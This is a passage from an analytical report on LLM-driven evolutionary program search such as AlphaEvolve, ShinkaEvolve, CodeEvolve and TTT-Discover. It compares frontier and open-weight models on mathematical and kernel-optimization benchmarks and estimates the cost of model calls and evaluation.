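*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, focuses more on the number of samples than on the price of the model. It attributes the thousands of samples that earlier systems needed to naive exploration, which makes poor use of knowledge already gained during the search. The company's post, also titled *ShinkaEvolve*, compares many existing systems to brute-force engines.

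One of their remedies is a different rule for choosing which program to rewrite next. In the version they prefer, program $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (F_i - m)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + N_i},$$

where $F_i$ is its score, $m$ is the median score, $N_i$ is the number of programs already derived from it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly scores count. The chance of choosing a program is proportional to its weight. A program of median score that nobody has rewritten yet has a weight of 0.5. A program with a much higher score and nine descendants has a weight of at most 0.1. The search therefore moves on from its favourites before it has produced dozens of variations on them.

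ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with the existing ones before testing it. If the code is nearly identical to something in the database, ShinkaEvolve uses a language model to assess whether the difference is meaningful, and can discard the program without testing it. Finally, it tracks which of several language models has produced the largest improvements and calls that model more often.

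Lange and colleagues released their code, but their best-known result, on packing circles, came from a mixture of closed frontier models. They therefore make a case that a search can be short, but provide little evidence about whether an open-weight model is good enough. They acknowledge that the price of using closed frontier models could exclude some researchers.

### The formulation matters more than the search

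In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) doubt that the elaborate search systems deserve much of the credit. Their criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did some of the research as an intern there.

They start from the evaluator. In the circle problem, the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. An answer is a list of 78 numbers, three for each circle, and the evaluator checks the list and returns the sum of the radii. Any program the model writes can only produce such a list, so the best possible score is fixed before the search begins.

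For some problems, people can raise this ceiling by allowing more kinds of solutions. One of AlphaEvolve's problems, an inequality from Fourier analysis, requires finding a function with certain properties, and the evaluator accepts only functions built in a particular way. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every search method they tried then found a better answer.

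They also argue that, within a given formulation, simple and complicated searches perform about equally well. Their simplest alternative asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. A slightly more complex one generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither uses scores to decide which programs the model sees. The first method has no settings of its own and the second has three, while ShinkaEvolve has tens. On most of the problems, at least one of the two simpler methods did as well as ShinkaEvolve or better.

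The argument is also about hints. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result, a suggestion to put larger circles near the centre, and recommendations for specific optimization software. If a competing system doesn't get the same hints, ShinkaEvolve may look more efficient because of what a person wrote in the prompt.

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that further progress depends mostly on the search space, the expert knowledge and the evaluation method, all of which people usually design by hand. Some researchers call evolutionary code search open-ended because a program can in principle do anything. Gideoni and colleagues reply that current systems are open-ended only in a limited sense, since they can't change the parts of the task that matter most.

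The model may still be important. In the tests on mathematical problems, every method used Gemini 2.5 models, and the two simple methods used only the strongest one. The results could support the frontier argument, because a strong model may make an elaborate search unnecessary. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that good organisation makes cheap models competitive, unless small models need organisation that large ones don't. That is possible, since Assumpção and colleagues found that their open-weight model did worse without CodeEvolve's extra components.

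The argument can be extended from mathematics to infrastructure, though this is an inference that Gideoni and colleagues don't make. Anyone can write the evaluator for the circle problem in a few lines. Scoring the scheduling function the way Google did requires a simulator and records of Google's own fleet, and scoring the tiling rule requires TPUs and the matrix shapes used for Gemini. An outsider with an excellent model couldn't score its suggestions for these problems, so the gain would go to whoever owns the evaluator and the fleet.

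Novikov and colleagues come closest to this when they predict that more people will see the value of setting up problems with robust evaluators, and that more valuable discoveries will follow. But the inference holds only for some kinds of optimization, because some infrastructure evaluators are public, including the processor simulator and the compiler in Google's 2026 projects.

### Finding an optimization and profiting from it

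The three explanations conflict less than they seem to, partly because they don't all answer the same question. Someone finds an optimization when a search produces a program that does better on the evaluator. Someone profits from it only by running the program often enough for the savings to exceed the cost. If the optimization saves a fraction $s$ of a bill $B$, and the search, checking and installation cost $C$ in total, the net gain is

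$$sB - C,$$

which is positive only when $B > C/s$. Suppose finding and installing a 1% saving costs \$50,000. It pays off for anyone whose bill over the lifetime of the optimization exceeds \$5 million. If the cost falls to \$5,000, a bill of \$500,000 is enough. A cheap search therefore increases the number of organisations that can profit, but the largest gains still go to those with the largest bills. Cheaper models also don't remove the cost of building an evaluator and checking the result, which may be most of $C$.

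Novikov and colleagues make a similar point about Google's results. AlphaEvolve worked on parts of the company's systems that run repeatedly over a long time, so any improvement to them is highly valuable.

The group that finds an optimization may not be the one that benefits most from it. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve the training of mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, process each piece of text. ShinkaEvolve found an extra term for the formula that spreads work among the experts during training. The search took 30 rounds and trained only small models. The formula is published, so any developer can use it. If it also helps at much larger scales, the companies with the most expensive training runs will save the most.

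Discovery could therefore take few resources while most of its value still goes to a few companies. A discovery might also require a frontier model and then spread easily. The scheduling function could spread easily because Google printed all of it in the white paper.

### Four questions that separate the views

What remains in dispute comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer.

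- Does a stronger model find better programs when the prompt, the budget and the evaluator stay the same? If frontier models are essential, a weaker model should still fall short after many more attempts. If a cheap search can replace them, the extra attempts should close most of the gap.
- How much does a whole search cost, including the tests as well as the calls to the model? A low price per call matters little if the weaker model needs many more candidates and each test is expensive.
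- How much of a result came from people, through the formulation, the hints in the prompt and the seed program? If Gideoni and colleagues are right, changing these should affect the result more than replacing the search system.
- Can people outside Google find and use the same kinds of savings without its simulators, chips and data centers? If they can't, a cheap search with an open-weight model could set mathematical records and still have little effect on the cost of training AI.

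## Whether stronger models find better programs

Few published experiments change the language model while keeping the rest of the search the same. Google DeepMind ran one on FunSearch and one on AlphaEvolve, and other groups have since run several with open-weight models. The stronger model usually does better, but on many problems its lead is small, and a weaker model can close the gap with more attempts or with training during the search.

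### FunSearch with an open model and with none

In the supplement to their FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared Codey, the Google model behind their main results, with StarCoder, an open-weight code model with 15 billion parameters. They also tried replacing the language model with a simple procedure that inserted a randomly chosen operation, such as an addition or a logarithm, at a random point in the program and deleted or altered some existing operations.

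The task was to find a particular set of 3,003 vectors, which helps mathematicians combine small cap sets into large ones. Each method had five runs. Codey found the whole set in two runs and StarCoder in none, but StarCoder's sets were large enough to beat the best lower bound on the cap set capacity known before FunSearch. Random mutation did much worse, falling at least 240 vectors short in every run even after more than 50 million programs. The language models had about 2.5 million programs each.

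So FunSearch needed a language model, but the test is weak evidence that the choice of model mattered. Two of the ten runs succeeded, and if the models were equally good, both successes would still come from Codey two times in nine.

Random mutation also had more help than the comparison suggests. The researchers tuned it so that it could, in principle, reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and they repeatedly had to add operations they had missed. It still did better than they expected, which they attributed to the rest of the system. Other tests in the supplement support this explanation. Results worsened most when the researchers removed the skeleton or stopped showing the model earlier programs, and no run found the full set in either case.

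Novikov and colleagues later wrote that FunSearch got no benefit from larger models. FunSearch's supplement doesn't quite show this, because it compares Codey with only one open model, which did slightly worse, and includes nothing stronger than Codey. The claim may still be right, because a model that writes correct, varied Python is probably enough to rewrite one short function, and better planning would help little with so small a task. If so, the finding applies to FunSearch's kind of search but not to AlphaEvolve, where the model edits whole files.

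### AlphaEvolve with only a small model

Google DeepMind tested whether stronger models find better programs in an ablation of AlphaEvolve, removing one component at a time to see how much worse the system did at finding matrix multiplication methods that use fewer multiplications. One version used "a single small base model", presumably Gemini 2.0 Flash, instead of the usual mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Others lacked evolution, background information in the prompt, the rewriting of instructions, or the freedom to edit the whole file.

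Novikov and colleagues plot the average result of three runs against the share of the computing budget spent, and conclude that every component, including the stronger model, significantly improves the results. The stronger model's effect is plausible because the best programs needed coordinated changes to several parts of the code.

This is the main published support for their claim that AlphaEvolve gets better as its language model improves, and it is thin:

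- The researchers varied the model on one task only. They ran a second ablation, on how many equal spheres can touch a central one, but it tested only evolution and background information.
- They published a chart without a table. Its vertical axis combines all the matrix sizes into one score, so a reader can't tell whether the small model would have missed the famous 48-multiplication method or only some less important ones.
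- Removing Pro also removes the mixture, and mixing models sometimes helps in itself, as Georgiev and colleagues found. Some of the loss may therefore come from having one model instead of two.
- The search stopped at a fixed budget, which leaves open whether the small model would have caught up with more.

Showing that results improve steadily with model strength would also require testing at least three models of different strengths, but the ablation has only two settings. Both use Gemini, so the ablation provides no information about open-weight models.

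### An open-weight model against Gemini 2.5

CodeEvolve provides a more detailed comparison. Assumpção and colleagues ran it on nine problem instances from AlphaEvolve's list, once with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, and once with a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Gemini 2.5 is a generation newer than the models AlphaEvolve used.

Seven of the nine instances are geometric. The goal is to pack circles into a square or rectangle so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, to fit 11 or 12 unit hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon, or to place points so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them is as small as possible. The other two are inequalities from mathematical analysis.

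| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B | CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
| 32 circles in a square | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | higher | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.94191 | 4.01092 | 4.00001 |
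| 16 points in the plane | lower | 12.88927 | 12.88925 | 12.88923 |
| 14 points in space | lower | 4.16585 | 4.16765 | 4.16579 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | 1.55438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.96102 | 0.88110 | 0.87067 |

The paper's headline result is that CodeEvolve matches or beats AlphaEvolve on five of the nine problems, counting the better of its two set-ups for each problem. Gemini 2.5 alone also does so on five, and Qwen alone on three. Qwen, the open-weight model, did better than Gemini on four problems and worse on five. It fell furthest behind on the hexagons. Its hexagon for 11 tiles has sides 2.5% longer than AlphaEvolve's, while Gemini's are 0.2% longer.

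Qwen was much cheaper than Gemini. On the 26-circle problem, it passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 model calls, which cost about \$6. Gemini needed about 400 calls, which cost about \$35, so each call cost about 13 times as much. Both runs took around six hours. Across all nine problems, the best runs cost about \$110 in total with Qwen and \$514 with Gemini.

Assumpção and colleagues gave the two models different budgets, so the comparison isn't matched. By default, Qwen had ten islands and 250 rounds, and Gemini had five islands and 200 rounds. On the first autocorrelation inequality, Qwen's best run lasted 54 hours and Gemini's lasted 17. This is a reasonable way to compare results per dollar, but it doesn't show how the models would do with equal numbers of attempts.

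The team also ran the 32-circle problem three times with each of four other models. The best runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached 2.93957, as Qwen did in another set of runs. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reached 2.93535, then 2.93957 with 50 more rounds.

Five quite different models reached the same result to five decimal places, which suggests that they had found the best possible packing or nearly the best. Stronger models got there sooner, and weaker ones caught up with more attempts. A problem like this can't show what a stronger model adds when there is still room for improvement.

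A much newer model may not clearly win when the program being evolved is a short function. Assumpção and colleagues compared their system, CodeEvolve, running on Qwen, with published results from Evolution of Heuristics, which used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI and, like FunSearch, evolves one component inside a fixed program. With the same number of calls, CodeEvolve did far better on online bin packing with large bins and far worse with small ones. It was slightly behind on finding short routes through 50 or 100 cities, and its best run tied on average on a factory scheduling problem. The search systems also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, but it fits the idea that a newer model can add little to a small function.

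### Why the inequality scores are misleading

CodeEvolve's worst result is on the second autocorrelation inequality. Assumpção and colleagues suggested a stronger model might help, but other results on the same problem point to a different explanation.

The problem starts from a function $f$ that is never negative. Treat it as the distribution of a random number, draw two such numbers and add them. The sum has its own distribution, written $f*f$, and the aim is to choose $f$ so that this distribution is as flat-topped as possible. The measure is

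$$\frac{\lVert f*f\rVert_2^2}{\lVert f*f\rVert_1\,\lVert f*f\rVert_\infty},$$

where the top is the total of the squared heights, and the bottom is the area under the curve times its peak height. The ratio can't exceed 1, and it gets close to 1 when the curve stays near its peak wherever it isn't zero. A candidate program describes $f$ as a row of steps, and more steps allow a finer shape.

The AlphaEvolve figure that CodeEvolve uses, 0.961, is newer than the white paper, in which Novikov and colleagues raised the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in May 2025. According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), another group then raised it to 0.9015, and about six months after the white paper, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to reach 0.9610 with a function of 50,000 steps.

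CodeEvolve's best score in the main comparison is 0.881, but a separate set of Qwen runs, meant for comparing open-source systems, reached 0.901. That is better than AlphaEvolve's original result in the white paper and about 6% below the later one.

For circles, the mismatch favours CodeEvolve. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's original scores of 2.63586 and 2.93794, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues list later AlphaEvolve scores of 2.635983 and 2.939572. CodeEvolve beats the original scores on both square packings but only ties the later ones, including for 32 circles, where it claims a new record.

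According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, AlphaEvolve used the same Gemini 2.0 models to reach scores of 0.8962 and 0.9610. If so, changing how people set up the search raised the score by 0.065. Swapping Gemini 2.5 for Qwen in CodeEvolve changed the score by 0.010.

CodeEvolve's shortfall is probably due in part to its short time limit per candidate. Its best Qwen run for this inequality gave each program 60 seconds, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues allowed ten minutes, and Wang and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve allowed 1,000 seconds on the closely related first inequality. Models much smaller than Qwen3-Coder-30B have also scored about 0.947 in other systems, so a weak model probably isn't the main reason for the shortfall.

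### Training an open-weight model during the search

Both of those 0.947 results came from systems that train the model on the problem while they search.

ThetaEvolve's 8-billion-parameter model is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger R1 model. Wang and colleagues tested this model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one on four problems, with three runs each, and compared searches with and without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning consistently gave better results. The trained model also made faster progress than the original on problems it hadn't trained on, so it seems to have learned something general about improving programs.

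ThetaEvolve's main result is that the 8B model improved two records from the AlphaEvolve work. For the 26 circles, it reached 2.63598308, against 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve, and it beat AlphaEvolve even without training. Its evaluator allowed circles to overlap by up to a millionth, but correcting for this lowers the result by at most 0.000026, much less than the lead of 0.00012. The correction could easily erase the lead of 0.00000025 over ShinkaEvolve, so that comparison is best read as a tie.

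The other record, on the first autocorrelation inequality, needs more caution. The problem asks for a distribution where the sum of two independent draws has the lowest possible peak. ThetaEvolve reported 1.50313, against 1.50316 for AlphaEvolve, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that this run started from AlphaEvolve's own construction. Starting from scratch, ThetaEvolve reached 1.50681, which is worse than both of AlphaEvolve's published results. The small model made a useful improvement to Gemini's construction but did not find one as good on its own.

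#### TTT-Discover

Yuksekgonul and colleagues at Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions developed a related system called TTT-Discover. It uses test-time training (TTT), which means the model keeps learning while it works on the problem. Their main model was gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. In each of a run's 50 rounds, the model writes 512 answers, the evaluator scores them, and the system adjusts the model. They trained the model through Tinker, a paid training service, for about \$500 a run.

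Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a search needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover therefore weights each answer $a$ by

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R}},$$

where $R$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how much the best answers count. Suppose one kernel takes 2,000 microseconds and another 1,900, and the score is speed relative to the slower one. The scores are 1.00 and 1.05, which ordinary training would treat as nearly the same. With $\beta = 50$, the faster kernel gets about 14 times the weight. (The system adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives the model too little to learn from later.)

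The system also chooses which earlier program each answer starts from. It favours programs with a high-scoring descendant, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

The researchers ran the same method with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, which makes this the clearest matched comparison of open-weight models. They also gave gpt-oss-120b the same number of attempts without training, first as 25,600 independent answers and then with OpenEvolve. One of the problems, from Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often.

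| Method | Model | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First inequality (lower) | Second inequality (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | none | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, white paper | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 |
| AlphaEvolve, later | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Independent answers | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
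| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |

The larger model did better on all three problems. On the Erdős problem, only the larger model set a new record. Qwen3-8B fell just short of the best human result, while gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times the margin by which AlphaEvolve had beaten the human one.

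Training could also make up for a much smaller size. On both inequalities, Qwen3-8B with training beat gpt-oss-120b without it, although gpt-oss-120b has about 15 times as many parameters. On the Erdős problem, gpt-oss-120b without training did better when it wrote 25,600 independent answers. The OpenEvolve results probably understate what the larger model can do, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off. The paper gives a single figure for each method on these problems, without the spread between runs.

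With training, gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's latest results on two of the three problems and came close on the third. A mathematician at Sapienza University of Rome reviewed the two records and confirmed that anyone can easily verify them by evaluating the published functions.

TTT-Discover also worked on code for AI hardware. The online community GPU MODE had held a contest for the fastest version of an operation used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. On an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Without TTT-Discover's training, the best of 25,600 answers from gpt-oss-120b took 5,390 microseconds, too slow for the top five. After training, the model produced a kernel that took 1,161 microseconds. That kernel was also the fastest on three other chips, although the search had timed candidates only on the H100.

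The contest's organisers noted that the kernel stores some numbers at lower precision. The rules allow this, but it could cause numerical problems in a full system. In a second contest, on a component of DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover came close to the best human entries without beating them.

#### Cheaper ways to learn during a search

Training a large model is expensive. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues try to avoid most of that cost by leaving the model unchanged and having the system write lessons from earlier attempts into a memory, which it adds to later prompts. They ran Qwen3-8B in the TTT-Discover system with training, with the memory instead, and with neither. They conclude that, in the settings they tested, the memory is an effective replacement for training and uses less compute.

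Unlike training, a memory doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so in principle it also works with closed models. If it works as well as training, open-weight models lose one of their advantages.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) splits the work between two models. A small one suggests a strategy, a larger one turns it into code, and the system trains only the small one. The reasoning is that reliable code often needs a large model, and that a single score can't separate a bad idea from a bad implementation. The design assumes that a search needs a strong model mainly to write code and a small one can learn which ideas to try.

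### Three inexpensive models from 2026

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, under the same conditions. All three cost \$0.15 per million input tokens and \$0.47 to \$0.60 per million output tokens. A low price doesn't make a model open-weight. The evidence about open weights is strongest for DeepSeek's model, which VentureBeat (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, includes in a comparison of open-weight models.

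In AgenticEvolve, each island has an agent, a language model that works through a long conversation and can use tools. Between official tests, the agent can write and run its own experiments. In one run on online bin packing, for example, it generated 400 practice sequences and measured where best fit wastes space. It found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, which no item could fill. It used this finding to build a rule that estimates how much space each placement will eventually waste, and its first official submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

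The team ran the system with and without these experiments, and ran OpenEvolve with the same models. Each version had five runs per model. They tested the resulting rules on the smallest of the four bin packing benchmark sets from the FunSearch paper, where FunSearch's rule has an excess of 5.3% and best fit has 5.8%.

| Model | AgenticEvolve | AgenticEvolve without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
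| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.92% | 5.12% | 5.12% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.14% | 5.61% | 4.95% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.10% | 5.32% | 5.50% |

Letting the model run experiments reduced the excess by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The choice between the three models mattered less, and the best one depended on the task. DeepSeek's model was best at bin packing and Qwen's at a job scheduling problem, but neither ranking is firm because there were only five runs each, with a good deal of variation between them. The test also can't show what a frontier model would have added, since the three models have similar prices and none is the strongest available.

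Surprisingly, without experiments, the models in the last two columns found rules only about as good as FunSearch's, even though they are almost three years newer than the models FunSearch used. They used at most 180 candidates, whereas FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples, so the newer models seem to have reduced the number of attempts rather than improved the rules.

The larger gain came from a search in which the model has to plan experiments, write the code for them and interpret the results over a long conversation. FunSearch did not use Codey this way. A stronger model may therefore matter partly because it makes a different search design possible, a benefit that would be missed by an experiment that tests several models in the same simple loop.

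### What counts as frontier

The main models in ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover are newer than the Gemini 2.0 models that AlphaEvolve used. The name of ThetaEvolve's 8B model includes the date 28 May, less than two weeks after the date on the AlphaEvolve white paper. OpenAI published the documentation for gpt-oss-120b, which TTT-Discover uses, in August 2025, about eight months after the first Gemini 2.0 model appeared. Assumpção and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 as a stand-in for a frontier model.

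So a headline such as "open-weight model beats AlphaEvolve" often compares a newer open model with an older closed one. The result is still informative. If AlphaEvolve's discoveries required only a model as capable as Gemini 2.0, the Erdős result suggests that open models soon met that requirement, at least for some problems. On the Erdős problem, gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve with 25,600 separate attempts alone. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the same number of separate attempts didn't reach even the best human result, and the open model beat AlphaEvolve only after training.

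The other possibility is that each stronger model keeps finding improvements that weaker ones miss. TTT-Discover's results give this some support, because gpt-oss-120b beat Qwen3-8B on every problem where there was room for improvement. Both are open-weight models, however, so the comparison doesn't directly test a closed frontier model. CodeEvolve's comparison with Gemini 2.5 is closer to such a test, but the results were split almost evenly, the budgets were unequal, and both models were close to the limit on several problems.

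The circle-packing problems are popular with developers of open-source systems because they are quick to score and AlphaEvolve's results are public. They are a poor test of whether frontier models have an advantage, since models of very different strength now reach the same packing. Running the same search with a current frontier model and a current open-weight one would give a clearer answer on problems without a known ceiling, such as speeding up a kernel or improving the Erdős bound.

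## What a search costs in model calls and evaluation

The \$6 that CodeEvolve spent on the 26-circle problem with an open-weight model paid only for model calls. A search must also run every candidate program, and on some problems the tests cost far more than the model. The whole bill is

$$\text{cost} = N\,(t\,r + h\,q),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $t$ is the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per candidate, $r$ is the price of a token, $h$ is the number of hours it takes to test a candidate, and $q$ is the price of an hour on the machine that runs the test. So $tr$ is what one candidate costs in model calls, and $hq$ is what it costs in evaluation compute.

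In practice $tr$ is a sum of input and output charges, because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. $N$ has to include candidates that crash or time out, since they also use tokens and machine time. Peng and colleagues include them when they compare AgenticEvolve with OpenEvolve.

A cheaper model lowers only $r$. To compare the two parts in dollars, suppose renting one processor core costs 5 cents an hour, an old graphics chip such as NVIDIA's Tesla T4 costs 50 cents, and a current AI chip costs \$2. These are round numbers for illustration.

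### FunSearch: about a thousand dollars a run

Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the most complete cost estimate for one of Google's program searches. It assumes a run that generates two million programs, roughly what FunSearch needed to find the full set of 3,003 vectors used to build large cap sets. With StarCoder as the model, the run would use 15 NVIDIA A100 chips and five servers, each with 32 evaluators, for two days. They estimated that it would cost \$800 to \$1,400 on Google Cloud and use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder. They expected better engineering and newer hardware to reduce both figures.

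That is 0.04 to 0.07 cents per program, including the test. The 160 evaluators had a combined 7,680 hours, or at most 14 seconds per program. At 5 cents an hour, they would account for a quarter to a half of the estimated cost, even though each test was very short.

The estimate is for a run of this size, not for the whole discovery. StarCoder never found the full set, and the supplement gives no price for Codey, the model that found it.

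The older method also took a lot of computation. The researchers ran a conventional solver on the same problem, splitting each attempt into 1,024 parallel instances and running each for at least 50 hours. That came to more than 51,000 solver-hours per attempt. The solver still failed to find the 3,003-vector set, even with extra constraints that experts had worked out by hand.

### AlphaEvolve: no total, but some later figures

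The AlphaEvolve white paper gives no total budget for any result, whether in tokens, hours or dollars. The closest figures are the thousands of samples and roughly 100 compute-hours per candidate mentioned earlier, which Novikov and colleagues don't break down by result. They also don't say whether a compute-hour means an hour on an ordinary processor or on an accelerator chip. At the prices assumed above, an accelerator hour costs 40 times as much.

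Google researchers have since published figures for other searches. Georgiev and colleagues report that beating the best earlier bound on one autocorrelation inequality cost "a few USD" in model calls, using many runs of the cheapest model. The more capable model they tested needed about half as many calls, but cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token.

These numbers show when a cheap model saves money. Let $C$ be the price of a call to the expensive model and $e$ the cost of a test. If the cheap model costs a fifteenth as much per call and needs twice as many candidates, it is the better buy when

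$$2\left(\frac{C}{15} + e\right) < C + e, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e < \frac{13}{15}\,C.$$

So the saving disappears once a test costs nearly as much as a call to the expensive model. On harder problems the cheap model needed even more calls, so the saving disappears at a lower test cost. One of these problems was the search for Nikodym sets (a kind of geometric construction over finite number systems). There the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so it offered no saving.

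Georgiev and colleagues also ran the inequality search with 2 to 20 parallel threads, each making its own model calls. With 20 threads, the search passed the old bound much sooner but made more calls in total, and testing hours rise in proportion to calls. A team that can wait can therefore get the same result with fewer calls and less testing.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more expensive search, which used AlphaEvolve to write the planning routine of a program that plays board and card games from the rules alone. One run generated about 6,400 candidates, read about 300 million tokens and wrote about 550 million. At the list price of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, those tokens cost about \$5,400, or 84 cents per candidate. That price doesn't include the matches played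 across a suite of games to score the candidates.

AlphaEvolve therefore isn't always cheaper than FunSearch, even though it uses fewer samples. This run had about 300 times fewer candidates than the FunSearch run that Romera-Paredes and colleagues priced, but each one cost more than a thousand times as much. Much of that difference probably comes from the amount of text the model wrote, about 86,000 tokens per candidate. A program of a few hundred lines needs far fewer, so most of the tokens were probably reasoning.

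None of these figures covers the scheduling function, the tiling rule or the other results on Google's own systems.

### Open systems: under a dollar in tokens

Records from open-source systems are more detailed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects 121 runs from four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, used five language models, and lasted 100 rounds each.

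| Per run | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 101 | 118 |
| Model calls | 134 | 512 |
| Tokens read | 1.7 million | 7.3 million |
| Tokens written | 535,582 | 2.7 million |

Model calls outnumber programs because some systems also use the model for other work, such as adapting the search strategy. More than half of the tokens the models generated were reasoning tokens.

At the October 2026 list price that Peng and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, \$0.15 per million tokens read and \$0.60 per million written, the typical run would cost

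$$1.7 \times \$0.15 + 0.535 \times \$0.60 \approx \$0.58.$$

The largest token counts in the table would cost about \$2.70, and all 121 runs together about \$89. Pelleriti and colleagues paid different amounts because their runs used other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. A different model would also write a different number of tokens. If a stronger model cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, the price gap in the test by Georgiev and colleagues, the typical run would cost about \$13.

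DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its normal input price for text that its servers have recently processed and cached. This discount matters most for systems such as AgenticEvolve, whose agents resend the earlier part of a long conversation with each request.

The number of model calls is a poor guide to a search's price. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) reports measured costs for OpenEvolve and for GeoEvolve, which adds four agents and a library of geographical knowledge to the same kind of loop. GeoEvolve made about twice as many calls as OpenEvolve but read about half as many tokens (1.7–1.9 million against 3.7–4.0 million). At DeepSeek's price, even 4.0 million tokens cost about 60 cents.

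Much of this small expense is wasted. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the best program of a run was typically only four to six rewrites away from the seed program, so most of the roughly 100 candidates did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The typical run found its best program by the halfway point on the programming tasks and by about the three-quarter point on the mathematical ones.

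A search may be able to finish with fewer model calls and tests. The same researchers took programs from the middle of a run and used an ordinary optimization routine to adjust their numerical settings, which took one extra model call and 24 tests per program. This matched or beat the complete run's best score on 13 of the 15 programs they compared, but it works only after the search has found a good structure for the program.

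### When the tests cost more than the model

At DeepSeek's prices, a candidate in the typical open run costs a little over half a cent in model calls. Testing it costs more than that if it takes over about seven minutes on one processor core, or about ten seconds on a \$2-an-hour chip. In the game-playing search, where model calls cost 84 cents per candidate, testing costs more than the calls only after about 17 core-hours, or 25 minutes on the chip.

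#### A packing problem

A circle-packing search might test 1,000 candidates, giving each one minute on one core to find the best packing it can. On the mathematical tasks in the data from Pelleriti and colleagues, the models read about 13,500 tokens and wrote about 6,900 per program. At that rate and DeepSeek's prices, the model calls would cost about \$6. The tests would take 17 core-hours, which would cost less than a dollar or take about two hours on an eight-core laptop.

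If each test ran for 1,000 seconds, the limit AlphaEvolve used on some mathematical problems, the tests would take 278 core-hours and cost about \$14, more than twice as much as the model. The total would still be about \$20, which a student could afford.

#### Machine learning and forecasting

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, a 2026 *Nature* paper from Google, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues describe ERA, a system that uses a language model to rewrite scientific software and scores each version on data. ERA arranges the programs in a tree, and several of its searches grew to about 1,000 candidates. The supplement lists the average token count and test time per candidate. The table below converts these into costs for 1,000 candidates, using the machine prices assumed above and pricing the tokens as if ERA had used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

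| Task | Test time per candidate | Machine-hours | Testing | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions | 1.2 min (CPU) | 20 | \$1 | \$3 |
| Combining batches of single-cell data | 8.0 min (T4 GPU) | 133 | \$67 | \$5 |
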